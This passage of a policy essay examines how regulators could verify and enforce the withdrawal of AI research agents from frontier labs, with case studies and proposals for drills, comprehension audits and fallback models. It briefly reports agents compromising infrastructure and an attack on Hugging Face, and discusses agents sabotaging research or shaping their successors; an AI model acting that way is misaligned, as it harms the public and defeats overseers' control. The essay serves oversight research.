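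Interviews can help with such projects, particularly if the inspector chooses whom to talk to and managers aren't in the room. Site visits are most useful at short notice, when an inspector can pick a machine, see what it is running and look for the same job in the records. Anyone hiding an operation would then have to disguise it in the logs and the cloud company's bills and also deceive the staff. This makes cheating harder but not impossible, and the inspector would need the skill to notice when records don't match. Lau and colleagues report that in September California set up frameworks to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These could eventually supply some of the inspectors.

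### Verification in the two bills

Of the two bills in Congress, only the AI Kill Switch Act requires anyone to check that a shutdown order has been carried out. The company would have to confirm to the Secretary of Homeland Security that it had complied, and the Secretary would then verify this by audit or other means. The bill would also require companies to maintain an off switch, so the Secretary could find out before an emergency if a company lacked one.

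The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent step for its emergency orders. An order would set a timetable for compliance and the conditions for lifting it, but the Commerce Secretary would depend largely on the company's word, on informants and on the threat of prison. The bill would license independent organizations to assess developers. The Secretary might require one of them to inspect the company before lifting an order, but the bill doesn't make this mandatory.

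The Kill Switch Act has a better check than the FRONTIER Act, but it covers less because its listed powers leave out training. An audit under it could correctly find that a company had shut a model down while the company lawfully went on training the model's successor with other agents. Adding the audit to the FRONTIER Act would fix this, provided the auditors could see job histories and access logs inside the research clusters.

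Even then, an order would trigger the audit, and nobody issues an order when a default-off authorization expires. A law creating such an authorization would have to make the expiry date trigger the audit instead.

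## Whether the authority would really refuse

Even an honest, competent regulator could renew the authorization every time if the disadvantages of refusing always seemed to outweigh the benefits.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described part of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses have arranged so much around the technology that changing it has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming." In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission considered the motor car in the early twentieth century and worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

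Over half a year, the evidence that automated research was dangerous grew, and so did the disruption a ban would cause. In February 2026, agents led under 1% of Anthropic's research, so a ban on agent-led work would have hardly disrupted the company, but a regulator would have had little evidence to justify one. By August, agents led 26% of Anthropic's research, and OpenAI's AI had attacked Hugging Face.

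Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. A renewable authorization follows this advice by requiring a new decision on a known date, but it helps only if the regulator learns faster than the lab becomes dependent. A regulator that granted a one-year permission in January 2026 would not have had to review it until after all of this had happened.

Governments have sometimes overcome the tendency that the dilemma describes. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though refrigerators and air conditioners around the world relied on them. The phase-out was much easier because chemical companies had substitutes.

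### A threat that is hard to carry out

Better foresight would solve Collingridge's problem, but not the one that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott describe in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In their example, nobody ought to build houses on a certain flood plain, and the government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. People would build elsewhere if they believed this. But they know that once there are enough houses, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood, so they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees.

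Economists call this time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes, and people who expect this plan for it. Regulators make very large banks write plans for their own failure partly because of a similar worry.

A lab that depends on its agents is in the position of the people on the flood plain. Suppose it first decides whether to prepare for a refusal, by keeping its staff in practice and a fallback model ready. This costs it $1 billion. Later, the regulator finds a fault in the agents and has to decide whether to renew. All the figures here are invented:

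- Renewing would cause $6 billion of expected harm to the public.
- Refusing would cost the public $4 billion in lost research if the lab had prepared, and $10 billion if it hadn't.
- Refusal would cost the lab itself $5 billion if it had prepared, and $12 billion if it hadn't. The lab can lose more than the public because some of its customers would simply move to rivals.

| Lab's earlier choice | Public's loss if the regulator refuses | Public's loss if it renews | What the regulator does | Lab's total cost |
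|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | $4 billion | $6 billion | Refuses | $6 billion |
| Don't prepare | $10 billion | $6 billion | Renews | Nothing |

The regulator makes the sensible choice in each row, but as a result a lab that prepared loses $6 billion and one that didn't loses nothing. A lab that foresees this will not prepare, and may deliberately hand more work to its agents. If the regulator could bind itself to refuse in either case, the lab would lose $6 billion with preparation and $12 billion without it, so it would prepare. The public would then lose $4 billion instead of $6 billion.

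Preparation changes the regulator's decision only when the expected harm is between $4 billion and $10 billion. Below that range, the regulator would renew even if the lab were prepared, and above it, the regulator would refuse even if the lab were unprepared. Preparation is therefore needed to make the threat of refusal credible in moderately bad cases, such as a lab whose staff can no longer explain its experiments. After a catastrophe, the regulator would probably refuse whether or not the lab had prepared.

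A real lab wouldn't be certain that the regulator would give in. With these figures, it would prepare if it thought an unprepared lab had more than a 50% chance of being refused. Suppose better tools and training reduced a prepared lab's loss from refusal to $2 billion. Preparing and being refused would then cost $3 billion in total, and the lab would prepare if it thought that chance was above 25%. So when rollback is cheaper, the regulator's threat can be much less believable and still lead the lab to prepare.

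Cheaper rollback doesn't remove the problem, because the example also assumes that a fault is certain. If the chance is one in ten, preparing costs the lab $1.5 billion on average ($1 billion plus a tenth of $5 billion), while not preparing costs at most $1.2 billion. Even a regulator that never gave in couldn't persuade this lab to prepare. The regulator would do better to require the preparation as a condition of the first authorization, when the lab still depends little on its agents and withholding permission does the public little harm.

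The regulator also has reasons to be firm that don't appear in a single-round model. It will face the same lab again next year, and other labs are watching. If it gives in once, they will all learthat a lab can avoid revocation by becoming dependent on automated research, so a regulator might accept a $10 billion loss now to avoid larger ones later. This argument is sound, but it may not persuade officials who expect to leave before the next renewal.

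A default-off rule helps somewhat. If Congress has switched off the automatic extension, somebody has to sign and defend any decision to give in. But signing is easy, and the costs in the table are the same under either default.

### When a lab would have to refuse itself

If the lab's own board grants the authorization, the people deciding whether to revoke it would also bear the loss from doing so. They would give up their company's lead and some of their own wealth, mostly to protect others.

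In the example, suppose the company would bear $2 billion of the $6 billion in harm through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. A board that counted only the company's costs would renew, even if the lab had prepared well, because refusing would cost $5 billion. A regulator in the same position would refuse. The board would refuse only if rollback cost less than $2 billion or if the directors gave weight to harm suffered by outsiders, as the directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic may.

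Boards learn of problems sooner than a regulator would, and nobody can delay their decision by applying for a stay. OpenAI stopped parts of its own research within days of finding out what its agents had done in July, and stopped again in September. In both cases, however, compromised infrastructure and public embarrassment had already hurt the company, and it restricted the work for weeks rather than indefinitely. Those pauses are good evidence that executives will accept a short stop after an accident, but little evidence about whether they would turn down a renewal because their researchers' understanding had declined.

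The labs' leaders themselves seem to doubt that their companies would refuse. Some of the calls for outside restraint that Axios reported in September may be public relations, but they are also what one would expect from leaders who have that doubt.

### TikTok and the deadline that kept moving

In April 2024, Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025 to sell the app's US business. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline.

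TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty was roughly $850 billion, and few regulators will ever be able to threaten a stronger one. But on the day of the 9–0 ruling, the outgoing Biden administration indicated that it would not enforce the law, as Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) reported with some scorn. TikTok shut itself down in the United States for less than a day. Donald Trump took office on January 20 and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He had tried to ban the app in 2020 but had since found it useful for reaching young voters.

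Trump then extended the delay repeatedly through 2025. The law allowed one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced, which Trump did not do in January. Nobody stopped him, because courts rarely order prosecutors to bring a case, and the companies that benefited had no reason to sue.

TikTok signed an agreement for a US joint venture in December 2025 (NewsRadio 910 WLTP, *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture*, 2025). ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled, and users kept the same app (Techdirt, *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, 2026). In August 2026, the White House ended its ban on TikTok on federal devices, citing the new owners (PYMNTS, *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership*, 2026).

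This was arguably a partial success, since the threat did produce a change of ownership, about a year late. But ByteDance got that year because so many voters used the app that neither administration wanted to be the one to remove it.

This kind of dependence carries over only partly to a research lab. A refusal would stop agents from building the next model, but the public could keep using the current one, so 170 million people wouldn't suddenly lose a service they use. The legal lesson carries over better. Congress can write an authorization that expires on a set date regardless of what the regulator does, but it can't easily make the Justice Department punish a lab that continues after that date.

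### Huawei equipment in rural networks

American officials have long worried that China could spy through network equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. In March 2020, Congress passed a law to get this equipment out of US networks and to reimburse smaller carriers for replacing it. Many were rural companies that had bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap. That September, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reported that carriers estimated the replacement would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion in December.

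The FCC eventually approved $4.98 billion in costs. The increase was partly because Congress had opened the program to larger carriers. The FCC was $3.08 billion short, so it could pay carriers only about 40 cents for each approved dollar. Carriers were supposed to finish within a year of their first payment, but many said they couldn't without the rest of the money, and the FCC granted extensions. Its chair warned Congress that some rural areas could lose their only provider. In December 2024, nearly five years after the original law, Congress agreed to cover the shortfall.

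Unlike with TikTok, the government never changed its mind about Huawei. But it wouldn't cut off rural phone service to meet a deadline, so the carriers that depended on Huawei got more time and, eventually, a good deal of public money. The government also found it much easier to prevent new purchases than to remove old equipment. In 2019, before Congress had funded any removal, the FCC barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei.

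A regulator could use that difference by refusing to let a lab hand more work to its agents. This would be far less disruptive than making the lab take back work it had already handed over, and it would at least keep the next decision from getting harder.

In other respects, the comparison is loose. Frontier labs have far more money than rural phone companies, nobody's emergency calls depend on their research, and engineers can revoke an agent's access without physical work on a tower. The near tripling of the estimate is still a useful warning, because nobody has yet estimated what rollback would cost a lab.

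### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude is the case most like a withdrawal of research agents, because staff there had built AI into their daily work and then had to remove it. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Anthropic's terms forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose.

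After talks failed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to move its work to another provider, adding, "This decision is final" (Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026)). A Pentagon memo of March 6 told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that exemptions were possible only for critical activities where "no viable alternative exists."

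That exemption is reasonable for an army at war, and the military was using Claude in its operations against Iran at the time. But it creates the same incentive as in the renewal game. A unit could ask to keep Claude only if it had found no alternative, so a unit that looked for one risked losing Claude.

Staff soon behaved much as Kydland and Prescott would have predicted. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that some were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. Some people who did comply went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

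The early forecasts were for a slow changeover. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to begin the changeover in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The withdrawal went faster than that. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael said in an interview that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon therefore missed its deadline, but apparently only by weeks. In October, an executive at Palantir, whose Maven targeting system had relied on Claude, said that the company had replaced Claude with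 no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

Both men had reasons to call the change painless. Michael had written the memo that justified it, and Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon. But their accounts fit how the military used Claude. A former Pentagon official told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an agent acting freely. Research agents at a frontier lab are much harder to remove, because they also write the underlying software.

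The bigger difference is that the Pentagon replaced one company's AI with another's. OpenAI had signed its own deal as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and xAI's Grok was available too. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. Because the Pentagon never tried to do without AI, its experience is a poor guide to a refusal that covers all agents. It would be a fair guide if a regulator suspended one lab's agents but let the lab rent a rival's.

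The Pentagon was also a customer choosing its supplier, so the courts had less power over the outcome than they would over a refused permit. In August, a federal judge in California struck down its designation of Anthropic under one law but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). By then, the Pentagon had moved most of the work elsewhere.

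In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The court had apparently not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

In the California ruling, the judge observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and held that this was not "consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage. A lab could make the same argument against a regulator that called its agents unsafe but kept granting short extensions. The appeals court was more forgiving and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of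 examining every possible use of Claude, which would have taken longer and cost more.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes impose enormous losses and hold firm. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

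China grounded the plane the next day, and the European Union and many other countries followed on March 12. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said publicly on March 11 that the MAX was still airworthy, and didn't ground it until March 13, when it cited new evidence linking the crashes. By then, nearly all other regulators had grounded the plane.

The FAA then kept the plane grounded for 20 months. Boeing had about 5,000 orders for the MAX and went on building it for most of 2019, storing the finished planes, before stopping production in January 2020. It put the direct cost of the grounding at around $20 billion. Boeing kept predicting an early return, and in December 2019 the head of the FAA told Boeing's chief executive that the schedule was unrealistic. Boeing dismissed the chief executive later that month.

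Boeing depended very heavily on the MAX, but the public didn't. Airlines had 387 of the planes in service, out of more than 20,000 airliners worldwide. They cancelled flights and kept older aircraft flying, and most travelers barely noticed. In the renewal game, the public's losses restrain the regulator, and here those losses were small compared with Boeing's. The pandemic made them smaller still from March 2020, when airlines had more planes than they could use. The FAA might have held firm anyway, but the second half of the grounding tested its resolve much less than the first.

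Refusing authorization to one AI lab could likewise cause a huge loss for the company and a modest one for everybody else, as long as other labs carried on. Refusing it to all of them would be more like grounding every airliner. The MAX also had a defect that engineers could find and fix, whereas a regulator worried about cognitive debt or a misaligned agent may not know exactly what is wrong.

### What made the difference

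| Case | Visible deaths | Substitutes | Other governments | Way back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | None | Rival apps, which many users didn't want | US acted alone on the deadline | Sell the US business | A year of postponements, then a partial sale |
| Huawei equipment | None | Other makers' equipment, slow to install | Some allies, on their own timetables | None | Removal late and far over the first estimate |
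| Claude at the Pentagon | None | Other companies' models | US acted alone | Accept the Pentagon's terms | About 90% removed a week after the deadline |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 | Other aircraft | Nearly every regulator within days | Fix the software, retrain pilots | Held for 20 months |

The deaths probably mattered most. They made the harm of letting the plane fly obvious to people who knew nothing about aircraft, and no official wanted to answer for a third crash. Deaths also preceded India's ban on TikTok. India banned the app in June 2020, after a clash with Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers, and kept the ban in place for years. TikTok had perhaps 200 million users there, so popularity doesn't always prevent a ban. A regulator refusing a lab because its researchers had lost track of their own code would have no such event to point to.

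The public loses less from a refusal when there are substitutes, and the two withdrawals that went best both had good ones. In the Pentagon case, enforcement mostly worked even though nobody had died. For a lab, the substitute would be a fallback model or its own staff.

Several countries acted together, which made it harder for the FAA to hold out, since it would have been alone in vouching for a plane that others thought unsafe. Other governments could put the same pressure on an American AI regulator. But rivalry with China works against this, and in aviation China acted first and had little to lose, because the plane was American.

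A way to regain permission seems to help only if it depends on fixing something. Boeing knew roughly what it had to do to the MAX, and the FAA could check the work. With TikTok and Claude, the way back was a political bargain, so people had a reason to wait for one. The administration's current reviews of new models may be closer to a political bargain. The framework behind them was still unpublished in October, as Conner noted, so the public can't tell what a lab would have to fix.

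This evidence doesn't give the probability that a regulator would refuse, because four famous cases aren't a representative sample of withdrawals. People remember the withdrawals that caused a fight, while an agency that quietly refuses a permit and is obeyed rarely makes the news. The cases also leave out threats that worked so well that nobody had to carry them out. The MAX and TikTok cases differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each difference mattered.

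The regulator cannot control some of these conditions and would not want others to occur. But before the renewal date, it can make sure that the lab has a workable substitute for its agents and knows what it would have to fix to get them back.

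## Preparations that keep a return to human research possible

A lab can most easily prepare to lose its agents while it still has them, because the agents can help write records and explain code, and a team that struggles when practicing without them can turn them back on. A lab could do much of this preparation by itself, and a regulator could require the rest as a condition of authorization. Preparation makes refusing the agents less disruptive, which makes the threat of refusal easier to believe, but it doesn't make the agents safer.

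### People who keep working by hand

The simplest protection against fading skills is for some researchers to keep working without agents. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their task without AI, and that they rotate between assisted and unassisted work. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, rather than on autopilot, after it noticed a rise in errors during manual flying.

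A lab could keep 10% of its research staff as a standing reserve who never use agents, or set up a rotation in which all research staff work without agents 10% of the time. Either arrangement would reduce the lab's output by about 5% if agents double a person's speed, and by about 7.5% if they quadruple it.

A standing reserve preserves deep skills in people who could lead a rollback, but they may know little about systems they don't work on. Rotation keeps everyone slightly in practice and lets recent hires debug a training run themselves. An afternoon a week is probably too short for that, since a hard bug can take days. Five full weeks a year would take about the same total time and teach more.

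Most labs would do best to use rotation for the majority and keep a small reserve for the systems whose failure would stop everything else. Suppose a lab has 30 such systems and wants two people who can run each one by hand. If each person can cover three systems, the reserve needs only 20 people.

The reserve becomes a formality if the lab gives it old or unimportant code. Its members may also quietly use AI, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did. People who produce half as much as their colleagues will look bad in performance reviews. Mitchell and colleagues want organizations to drop productivity targets that discourage careful oversight, and members of a reserve would need the same protection. They might also need higher pay, because METR found it hard to recruit developers to work without AI.

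### Switching the agents off for practice

Even if a lab keeps a reserve, it has to switch the agents off for a while to find out whether the rest of the lab could cope without them. Engineers already run drills of this kind on other systems. Since 2006, Google has held company-wide exercises in which staff disable real services to see whether teams can recover. US nuclear reactor operators have to pass an operating test every year.

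Drills are good at exposing dependence that nobody knew about, such as a nightly script that uses a model to decide which failed jobs to restart. They are also the only direct way to measure recovery time, if they last long enough. People can spend a one-day drill reading papers, holding meetings and waiting for the agents to come back, but over several weeks they have to do the work themselves, and the lab can see whether they get faster.

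A drill can also test whether people catch mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. As American precedents, they cite the Transportation Security Administration, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories, which have to process samples whose correct results they don't know. AI companies have let outsiders test their AI monitors in this way, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

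Reviewers who suspect a test tend to behave differently, so the results would probably overstate how well they ordinarily perform. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors, but warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could later use in performance evaluations. If managers did so, staff would have a strong reason to learn what planted errors look like.

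The main drawback of a drill is lost output, which a lab can limit by involving only a few teams. But the lab can make the drill meaningless by choosing its strongest teams, or by having agents finish a month's work the week before. Outsiders should therefore pick the teams and give them little notice.

### Records written for people

Labs can also keep records so that the reasons behind decisions aren't lost. Agents can produce hundreds of files of documentation, but someone who has to take over a system quickly may get little use from them. A short note on each important choice would help more, provided it explained what problem the team was solving, which alternatives it rejected and what evidence would change its mind.

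Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't sway them. These notes would also preserve human reasoning that nobody could reconstruct later. Writing them for 15 minutes a day would take about 3% of each researcher's working time.

Records are the easiest of these measures to fake, because an agent can write the notes and nobody has to read them. Counting pages or checking that every section is filled in would not reveal this. A better test is to give the notes to a competent colleague from another team and ask them to make a small change to the system without AI. If the colleague is still lost after a day or two, the notes are inadequate. Naur would expect even good notes to omit part of what the original team knew, so a lab should expect them to shorten relearning but not replace it.

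### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, similar to a thesis defense, to address cognitive debt. Outside auditors choose a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it pauses until they can.

The proposal builds on Lin, Ge and colleagues' *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (2026). As Bodkin and colleagues summarize it, human oversight declines as automation grows, and once people's understanding falls below a critical level, they can still click "approve" but their approval adds nothing. Lin and colleagues call this level the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They recommend regularly checking what people understand without AI, and having the institution take corrective action when people fall short.

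A single threshold is probably too simple, since a team may understand a system's design long after it has lost track of the code. It also gives a lab no procedure to follow. Bodkin and colleagues provide a procedure by turning the threshold into questions that people either can or can't answer.

**Selection.** Auditors examine contributions, which are substantial pieces of work such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the lab trains a model. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or show signs of poor review, and others at random. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

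If a share p of all contributions would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits give 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or just over 99%. Rarer failures take many more audits to find:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
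| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. This is reasonable if auditors draw each contribution separately from the whole lab, but not if they save time by auditing several from the same team. Suppose the 17 audits cover only five teams, and each team understands either all of its work or none of it. The auditors then have only five chances to find a failure, and the probability of finding one drops to 76%. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every failure they see. If they miss half, 17 independent audits have about a 90% chance of catching at least one.

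One failure is weak evidence of how widespread the problem is. If just 5% of a lab's contributions would fail, 17 audits would still find at least one failure 58% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues treat a single failure as a reason for closer scrutiny, which seems right, but a regulator should have more evidence before refusing to renew an authorization.

Auditors prepare the examination without telling the team, then schedule it too soon for anyone to cram. It might last up to 90 minutes. The lab decides whom to send, though auditors can insist on anyone who had a material role. At least one person in the room must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. Contributors may use AI to find and display files but not to analyze them or compose answers, and they must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work.

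The contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their changes. Good familiarity with the results is enough. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands.

**Grades.** A team passes if its understanding is adequate in every part examined. It passes conditionally, with a deadline to repair the gap, if the gap is in a less important part or was left by a colleague who quit. It fails if it has even one critical gap. The grade measures the team's understanding, not the quality of its work. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure still passes because it knows exactly what it put off.

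When a team fails an audit, the contributors stop developing the work. The lab also has to hold back every release that depends on that work, including internal ones, until auditors verify that the team has filled the gap. If failures recur, the whole unit loses its authorization to release anything and has to withdraw what it already released. A team that doesn't meet the auditors in time faces the same restrictions as one that failed, until the meeting takes place.

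The team can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator or the body that accredits the auditors. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a new examination would give the team more time to study.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of lab staff's time, excluding onboarding and system access. A frontier lab can easily spare 150 hours, but auditors who know enough to question its researchers and don't depend on it for income are scarcer. The purpose of the audit is to get researchers to understand work that they now accept without reading, and the time this would take is a larger demand that the estimate leaves out.

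Teams might try to pass the audits by cramming or by having an AI feed them answers. The main defenses are short notice, unplanned follow-up questions, and a ban on punishing individuals for a poor result. The ban removes one reason to cheat, but a team still has another if its release depends on the result. Auditors might also slowly become more lenient, since failing a flagship model a week before its launch would take courage. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a frontier lab. If a pilot found no gaps, it could mean either that researchers understood their work or that the questions were too easy.

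Even a well-run audit of whether researchers can explain a system would not test whether they can run it, which is harder. A researcher could pass and still need a week to find a bug that an agent finds in minutes. A lab preparing for rollback therefore also needs drills in which researchers run the system without agents.

### Keeping an earlier model ready

A fallback model reduces the loss without restoring anyone's skills. In the main example of the loss model, a fallback model that made people 1.5 times as fast would raise output after withdrawal from 0.63 to about 0.95, cutting the loss from 68.5% to 53%. The fallback model could also help by explaining unfamiliar code.

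The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, mentions moving operations to an earlier version and also lists gentler steps. When writing the shutdown rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider slowing a model down, limiting its computing power or disabling one of its capabilities. Even without an emergency, a company that failed to maintain the shutdown capability required by the final rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, a tenth of the daily maximum for defying an order. The company would have 30 days to fix a technical defect without penalty.

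The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by Lifland and colleagues, proposes that labs use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. In effect, every lab would always work with a fallback model. In early December 2026, for example, labs could use only models finished by early March. OpenAI's agents were half as likely in March as in October to finish a two-to-four-hour research task unaided, which gives a rough idea of the difference in capability between older and newer models.

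Lifland and colleagues give several reasons for a delay. It would postpone the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. The public would probably get each model before the lab's researchers could use it, giving outsiders time to find its faults. The delay would also have the most effect when progress is fastest. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object.

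To enforce the delay, auditors would have to judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is doable "with some iteration." The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

A lab under this rule would at least know that its fallback model worked. But researchers who rely on a nine-month-old agent may be just as out of practice at doing research themselves as those who rely on the newest one.

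An older model may also have the fault that led to the withdrawal. If a regulator revoked authorization because a model had sabotaged research, its predecessor would come from the same lab, would probably have been trained on much of the same data, and might have helped to build the newer model. The lab may not know when the fault first appeared. Using a still older model reduces this risk but sacrifices more output. A model rented from a rival would be more independent, but the lab would have to expose its secrets to a competitor's system.

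If a lab merely stores its fallback model, the model can become a fallback in name only. The tools, permissions and chips around it change constantly, so after a year without use it may not run properly. Using it for real work one day a month would reveal such problems and take little effort.

### What banks' resolution plans achieved

Bank regulators have long made companies plan for events they badly want to avoid. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, also called living wills, showing how they could go through bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. Some of the early plans ran to tens of thousands of pages, but their length didn't show that they would work.

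In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly rejected five big banks' plans for their own failure, finding that the plans were not credible or would not support an orderly bankruptcy. The banks included JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. The regulators told each bank what was wrong and gave it until October 1 to fix it. Only Wells Fargo failed to do so, and in December the regulators barred it from setting up international banking units or buying nonbank subsidiaries. They accepted its revised plan the following April.

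This penalty was believable partly because it was modest. Wells Fargo could manage for a few months without new foreign units, and the public lost very little. An AI regulator could similarly bar a lab with a poor rollback plan from handing more work to its agents until the lab fixes specific faults.

Authorities may not use a plan even if it is good. When Credit Suisse was close to failure in March 2023, Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready that would have recapitalized the bank by imposing losses on bondholders. Instead, they spent a weekend arranging the bank's merger with its rival UBS. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that carrying out the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, later concluded that resolution had been a workable alternative.

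The merger may have been the better choice, but nobody had ever put so large a bank through resolution, and a crisis weekend is a bad time to try it for the first time. A lab can rehearse by taking the agents away from six teams and returning them a month later, while a global bank can't rehearse its bankruptcy with real depositors. Officials should find it easier to choose a plan that has already worked on a small scale.

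### What an authorization could require

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes four safeguards that could serve as a starting point, developed at a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Under the proposal, developers would thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, promptly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft by people or AI.

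Better understanding would help people take over, and the safeguard against misuse includes a plan for restricting or shutting down suspicious agents. None of the four requires that the lab be able to continue its research afterwards. An authorization could add that requirement by making a tested rollback plan a condition of renewal. The plan would name the people who take over each important system, the fallback model and the order in which agents stop. The lab would have to pass a drill of the plan every year. Without the drill, the plan could become as bulky and unconvincing as banks' early living wills.

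**Limits on dependence.** Clymer and colleagues also define when agents "automate most internal research and engineering." A lab reaches that threshold when losing its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. OpenAI asked nearly the same question in its staff survey, and the median answer was 40% of a team's headcount, just below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues meant the threshold as a communication tool, not a trigger for action, but a regulator could use it as a limit.

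Dependence rises as agents become more useful, so a cap on dependence would restrict gains from better agents as well as neglect of preparations. A cap of 50% would forbid a lab from letting its agents more than double its output, even if it kept the same number of staff and was fully prepared to return to human research. Someone who wants to slow AI down may see that as an advantage. Amodei's November principles for legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," and a cap on dependence would act as such a limit.

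A minimum level of output without agents is a better rule if the aim is only to keep rollback possible. The regulator could require a lab to be able to recover 80% of its pre-automation output within three months of losing its agents. The lab in the loss model, at 73% after three months, would narrowly fail. A lab that met the requirement could use agents as much as it liked. Since methods change and nobody will remember exactly what a lab could do in 2024, evaluators would have to measure output on a fixed set of tasks.

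**Decisions reserved for people.** Returning to human research is easier if people still choose what to work on. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies publish a list of decisions they will never delegate, which might include large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns. An authorization could make such a list binding. To check that people aren't just approving whatever agents propose, evaluators would submit deliberately flawed proposals and count how many are rejected. Reserving decisions for people causes delays, which matter more as the rest of the research speeds up.

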